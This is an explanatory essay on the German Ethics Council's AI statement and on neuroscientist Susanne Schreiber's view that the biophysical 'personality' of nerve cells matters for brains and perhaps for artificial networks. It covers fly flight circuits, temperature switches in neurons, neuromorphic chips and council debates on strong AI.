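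The argument from the 1% is weaker than it seems, however, because an experienced adviser who relies on her own judgement can't know who the exception is either, and she may be wrong more often than the software. If so, making it more work to follow the software would lead to worse decisions. When a lot is at stake for the applicant, it would be safer to ask for reasons both for following the software and for overriding it, though busy officials may still start copying the same two sentences into every file.

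Courts have begun to examine how people use scores. EU data protection law allows automated decisions only under certain conditions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in a case about Schufa, Germany's main credit-rating company, that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on the score. Later that month, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court sent the dispute over AMAS back to a lower court to examine this point. The law's conditions on automated decisions can therefore apply even when a person is involved at the end of the process, if that person merely passes the score on.

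### Praise, doubts and ChatGPT

Early press reaction was fairly friendly. According to Perlentaucher's *Stichwort Ethikrat*, a digest of the German press, Andrian Kreye of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* took the statement's main point to be that AI must remain a tool under human control. Björn Hayer welcomed the statement in the *Frankfurter Rundschau* as an heir to the Enlightenment. The digest contrasts Hayer, who trusted people much more than machines, with the columnist Sascha Lobo, who did not share that view. Abroad, Countercurrents' *Germany’s Ethics Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) was more mocking, presenting the council as typical of a country that turns almost every issue into a moral one.

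The German institute of auditors welcomed the council's view of the relationship between people and AI, according to PwC Plus's *IDW begrüßt Auffassung des Deutschen Ethikrats zum Verhältnis von Mensch und KI*. Counsellors found the statement useful but general. *Wenn der Chatbot weiß, wo es lang geht* (2024), an article on chatbots in counselling, cites it with a UNESCO text as an example of basic reflections on using AI, and looks for criteria specific to counselling.

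Simon presented the statement to the Bundestag's health committee in 2023. That November, the federal research ministry published a 1.6 billion euro AI action plan that promotes AI in health and education. The Ethics Council mentions both the presentation and the plan in its annual report but does not claim to have influenced the plan.

The criticism that the advice is too general is partly fair. Several recommendations ask for "appropriate" or "suitable" measures without naming any, so they give little help to an official who has to choose between two programs. It is harder to defend the claim that the advice is too cautious. The council wants superior medical AI for all relevant patients, complains that overly strict readings of data protection law can obstruct patient care and research, and asks the public to think less individualistically about data.

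Generative AI made part of the advice outdated. Simon (2023), in *KI Im Klassenzimmer*, her slides for a council event on chatbots in schools, says the statement's content was completed in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released. The council's summary mentions ChatGPT once, as an example of what AI can do. None of its ten recommendations on public communication covers machine-generated text or images, although Simon warned within months that such content could flood the web.

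She told IP that the development had overtaken her, which irritated her because she works on the subject so intensively. Many of her colleagues in computer science had felt the same. She thought the big change came more from a company's decision to give everyone access to an unfinished product than from any technical breakthrough. At its December 2023 event, the council took up what its school chapter had largely missed. In the transcript, *KI im Klassenzimmer* (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2023), the opening speaker concludes that schools can't simply ban ChatGPT and perhaps shouldn't want to.

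## How Schreiber compares artificial neural networks with the brain

In *Moody Nerve Cells*, an undated portrait by the Einstein Foundation, Schreiber says that current neural models, especially AI models, consider only which cells are connected to which, or "who talks to whom". She is convinced that the "personality" of individual cells also strongly affects what a network computes. She compares this to how a group of hot-tempered people will have a different discussion from a group of lethargic ones.

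The personality she describes is physical and depends on a cell's ion channels, the membrane pores that open and close to produce electrical pulses, and especially on when and how fast they open. In the Bernstein Network's October 2023 interview, *Following your own scientific interests*, she called the idea a hypothesis and applied it to the brain. In the portrait she goes further and hopes that her group's models of nerve cells will help improve artificial networks. Her experiments mainly concern the hypothesis about brains, so the hope about AI needs separate evidence.

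### Two equations

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit does one small calculation:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the numbers that arrive from other units, and the w's are the weights, or the strengths of the connections. The bias b shifts the total up or down, f is a fixed function, and y is the number the unit passes on. A common choice of f leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero. If a unit with this function receives 1 and 0.5, and has weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5, the total is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so it passes on 1. Training adjusts the weights and biases but not f, which is usually the same for every unit in a layer.

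For a nerve cell, neuroscientists still build on an equation that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 after experiments on squid:

C · dV/dt = I − gL(V − EL) − gNa·m³h·(V − ENa) − gK·n⁴·(V − EK)

V is the voltage across the membrane, t is time, and dV/dt is how fast the voltage changes. C, the capacitance, is the charge needed to change the voltage by one unit. I is the current coming in from other cells or from an electrode. The other three terms are currents through the membrane: a constant leak (L), a current through the sodium channels (Na) and one through the potassium channels (K). Each g measures how easily current flows when all channels of that kind are open, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe the channels' gates, so that m³h is the share of sodium channels that are open and n⁴ the share of potassium channels.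 These values move towards levels that depend on the voltage, and they move faster when the cell is warmer.

When the voltage rises far enough, the sodium channels open quickly and let in positive charge, which raises the voltage further. Then they close, the slower potassium channels open, and the voltage drops again. This makes one pulse and takes a millisecond or two. Two cells with the same connections and the same input current can still fire differently because one has more potassium channels or slower gates, a difference Schreiber calls personality.

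Schreiber's description of AI is a little too brief. Artificial networks also store the strength of each connection, and the bias gives each unit its own threshold, which makes the units somewhat individual. Large language models also use attention, which calculates for each text how much one word should affect another. But the basic units have no ion channels, and in most networks they are all of the same type, so her main contrast holds.

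### Flight muscles and warm cells

Schreiber's best example comes from the fruit fly. Her group worked with experimenters in Mainz on the nerve cells that control its flight muscles, and Hürkey and colleagues (2023) published the results in *Gap junctions desynchronize a neural circuit to stabilize insect flight*. A fruit fly beats its wings about 200 times a second. On each side of the body, the five motor neurons that drive one of the main flight muscles fire only a few times a second. They keep the muscle ready to contract, while the muscle's own stretching triggers each beat. If all five fired together, the muscle's power would rise and fall, so it is better for the fly if they fire one after another.

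Electrical synapses link these cells. In the fly, the five cells fired one after another in a fixed sequence. Neuroscientists usually expect such synapses to make cells fire together, because current flows through them directly from the cell with the higher voltage to the one with the lower, which evens out the difference. When the experimenters genetically weakened the synapses, the sequence broke down and the wingbeat became less steady.

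In the mathematical model, this results from weak links combined with a particular kind of cell. Roughly, a small push affects such a cell most just after it has fired. Suppose cell A fires slightly later than cell B. A's pulse then reaches B when B is most sensitive and makes it fire again sooner, while B's earlier pulse had little effect on A. B's lead grows until the pulses are spread out. If the same five cells have other ion channels, the same links can make them fire together.

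A researcher therefore could not tell from a wiring diagram alone whether these cells fire together or in turn. This finding is good evidence for Schreiber's hypothesis because the team had both a mathematical explanation and experiments that altered the circuit. However, the circuit is very small. Although the team found the same mechanism in several other insect species, a network of billions of cells may be less sensitive to such details, or sensitive in other ways.

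In the second study, *Temperature elevations can induce switches to homoclinic action potentials that alter neural encoding and synchronization*, Hesse and colleagues (2022) first used a model to predict what happens when a cell gets warmer. The gates speed up, but the membrane's capacitance hardly changes. In the model, this can switch a cell to a different way of producing pulses. One sign of the switch is that the same input can leave a cell silent or firing steadily, depending on what it was doing before.

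Schreiber's group then worked with Dietmar Schmitz at the Charité, whose team recorded from slices of hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. According to the Einstein Foundation portrait, a third of the cells of one type in mice and rats did switch when the temperature rose. In the model, cells that have switched tend to synchronise, as cells do in an epileptic seizure. The recordings support the switch in single cells but don't show that it causes seizures in a living animal. Schreiber only says that understanding the mechanism might one day help to predict seizures.

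Work outside her group also suggests that wiring alone is not enough to predict a network's activity. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, simulated pairs of networks with identical connections but different cell properties. The activity of one network was often a poor predictor of the other's, but recordings from a small number of cells were enough to make the predictions much more accurate.

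Researchers can still learn a lot from wiring. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen and colleagues built a model of 64 cell types from a map of the fly's connections and trained it to detect motion. Its predictions agreed with the findings of 26 earlier studies. The model cells were very simple and had no detailed ion channels, though training adjusted a few properties for each cell type. So cell properties matter in brains, but models may often need only a rough version of them.

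### What she has said about AI

Schreiber's earliest remark on AI in the council's published record is a question she asked the neurobiologist Stefan Remy at the hearing on 25 February 2021. According to the Deutscher Ethikrat transcript, she asked him to imagine that researchers knew everything about the brain and could reproduce it in a computer program, including the processes inside each cell and the neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of cells behave. She then asked whether anything in principle would still stop the program from having human abilities. She said that nobody knows whether or when strong AI will come, and she didn't answer her own question.

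In the October 2023 interview, Schreiber named AI as an example of a technology that brings ethical conflict. She said that it offers great opportunities, but that people must minimise the risks as they develop it, and that society needs to know about its "light and dark sides". She added that her group uses AI and machine learning.

In the 2023 interview, Schreiber called the brain one of the body's most energy-intensive organs and said she wanted to spend her prize money on studying the mitochondria in nerve cells. In the portrait, she describes grasshoppers, which recognise a mate's song with a network of about 100 cells. She says that this network and the human auditory cortex both keep electrical activity low to save energy. She thinks microchips modelled on neural networks face similar problems, because they have to save energy and space and work at different temperatures. She expects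 biological and artificial intelligence to benefit much more from each other in future.

In 2025 Schreiber was due to discuss consent, data privacy and AI in research with the French neuroscientist Hervé Chneiweiss, according to EBRAINS's *Ethics Dialogue* (2025). The transcript of the council's March 2026 hearing on neurotechnology lists no contribution from her.

Schreiber does not discuss in these remarks whether people could lose control of very capable AI or how likely a catastrophe would be. Her call to minimise risks is too general to show her position on either question.

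### Whether AI needs cells with personality

The fly study shows that evolution made use of differences between cells, but engineers don't have to. Mathematicians proved in the late 1980s that a large enough network of simple units can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs as closely as one likes. The theorem doesn't establish how large the network must be or whether training will produce the right weights, and for a long time that was a serious reservation. By 2026, however, networks built from weighted sums, fixed functions and attention were solving famous open problems in mathematics and finishing software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. These systems may still lack something, but they can do very difficult intellectual work without ion channels.

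A network of simple units can imitate a complicated nerve cell. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) trained artificial networks to predict the pulses of a simulated cell from its inputs, millisecond by millisecond. The simulation was a detailed model of a large nerve cell from a rat's cortex, and networks with five to eight layers predicted its pulses well.

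Both sides can use this result. Imitating one real cell may take a whole deep network, so anyone who calls an artificial unit a "neuron" is greatly simplifying. When the researchers removed one type of ion channel, the NMDA receptor, from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer was enough to imitate it. Much of the cell's complexity therefore came from a particular channel, as Schreiber would expect. But the deep network did imitate the full cell. If several layers of simple units can replace a complicated cell, then biological detail is one way to perform a computation, and the remaining question is what resources each way requires.

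Schreiber's side has its best argument on energy use. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, about as much as a dim light bulb, whereas data centres for AI use enormous amounts of electricity. Brain-inspired chips have already produced savings. In *Neural inference at the frontier of energy, space, and time*, Modha and colleagues (2023) reported that IBM's NorthPole chip processed 25 times as many images per unit of energy as a graphics chip made with comparable manufacturing technology. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu and colleagues (2025) adapted a small language model to an Intel research chip. The adapted model used about half the energy of a conventional language model on a small graphics processor and produced text up to three times as fast.

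These savings lend little support to the claim about personality, however. NorthPole saves energy mainly by keeping memory next to the computing circuits, so that data travels less. Its engineers learned from the brain's layout but didn't need to copy how its cells fire, and the chip's units still compute ordinary weighted sums.

Perez-Nieves and colleagues (2021) came closer to testing the claim in *Neural heterogeneity promotes robust learning*. They trained networks whose units send pulses, as nerve cells do, and let the units differ in how quickly the effect of earlier input fades. These mixed networks did better than uniform ones at tasks where timing matters, such as recognising spoken words, and their training was more robust. The mixture made little difference where timing carried little information. Something like personality gave the networks an advantage, but they were compared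 with other pulse-based networks, not with the kind behind today's leading models.

Schreiber's group has reproduced the fly's mechanism on a chip. In *Qualitative switches in single-neuron spike dynamics on neuromorphic hardware* (2024), Weerdmeester and colleagues used BrainScaleS-2, a chip from Heidelberg whose circuits imitate nerve cells electrically. By changing one setting of the artificial cells, they could make the cells in a small network fire together or in sequence without rewiring it. An engineer might use this to control a walking or flying robot efficiently. The paper does not show that this method improves a language model or an image classifier.

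Differences between cells may make a biological network robust to noisy input but also vulnerable to heat. Schreiber mentions temperature as a problem that brains and chips share. In her hippocampus study, a warmer cell can switch to a different way of firing, while a digital chip produces the same output at any temperature within its operating range.

At the 2021 hearing, the computer scientist Tanja Schultz said that Google trained its speech recognition on 100,000 hours of recordings. She estimated that a person would be 20 before hearing that much, so people must learn in some other way. This is still a fair point about children and language, but nobody has shown that ion channels explain the difference. Evolution, the body and the way the brain changes its connections are also plausible explanations.

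I accept Schreiber's claim for brains and consider it a promising research idea for chips, especially small ones that must react quickly on little power. There is no good evidence that the most capable AI systems need it.

It is easier to show that AI helps brain research than the reverse. Remy told the council in 2021 that older electrodes could record up to eight nerve cells at once and newer systems up to 10,000, and that researchers can no longer find the patterns in such data without machine learning. But Philipp Kellmeyer of the University of Mannheim warned in March 2026, according to the Deutscher Ethikrat transcript, that deep learning can predict a disease or a behaviour from brain data without an explanation anyone can follow. Schreiber's equations, by contrast, are useful because a researcher can see which ion channel makes the difference.

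### Her view and the council's

The council holds in "Mensch und Maschine" that human reason depends on a living body and a social life, and that nobody can fully simulate it. Schreiber has made a career of simulating nerve cells, but she can still agree with the council because a membrane equation describes only how a cell produces a pulse. The council treats questions about whether a belief is justified or a promise is binding as belonging to a separate level of description.

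Schreiber's research fits one part of the council's argument well. The council objects to treating thought as a program that could run anywhere, and her work shows that temperature, energy and the make-up of cell membranes affect what a network of neurons computes. If a wiring diagram alone leaves out much of the brain, the idea that reason is embodied may well seem more plausible.

But this is not enough to support the council's position. Ion channels complicate a simulation without making it impossible, and Schreiber's group routinely simulates them. If personality consists of conductances and gate speeds, a programmer can include it. Each success of her method therefore weakens the idea that the brain's biology limits simulation. Schreiber addressed this point when she asked Remy to assume that the program already contained the processes inside the cells.

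Remy thought that a model of the whole system could arrive at strong AI, though not soon, if it also received a simulated human development with sensory input and experience. This partly meets the council's demand for a body and a life among others. Another council member, the biochemist Hans-Ulrich Demuth, doubted that any computer could simulate the myriad molecules involved. Remy replied that a model needs only the parts that are essential to its function. Schreiber studies which parts those are, and her answer so far is that they often include ion channels.

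The practical obstacles are huge. Remy compared the 10,000 cells that researchers could record at once with the 86 billion in a human brain, which is about one in nine million. This gap is a reason to expect slow progress, but the council would need a different kind of reason to say that the obstacles can never be overcome.

At the hearing, Nida-Rümelin shared the expectation that machines might come to simulate almost everything, but insisted that simulated empathy is not empathy. Remy agreed that the brain he imagined would still be a simulation. No advance in neuroscience could refute this position, but Schreiber's equations can't support it either, because they predict when a cell will fire and would make the same predictions whether or not anyone felt anything.

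Schreiber took the possibility of strong AI seriously enough to ask about it in 2021, but her question doesn't show which side she took when the council's members disagreed about whether machines are in principle incapable of understanding.
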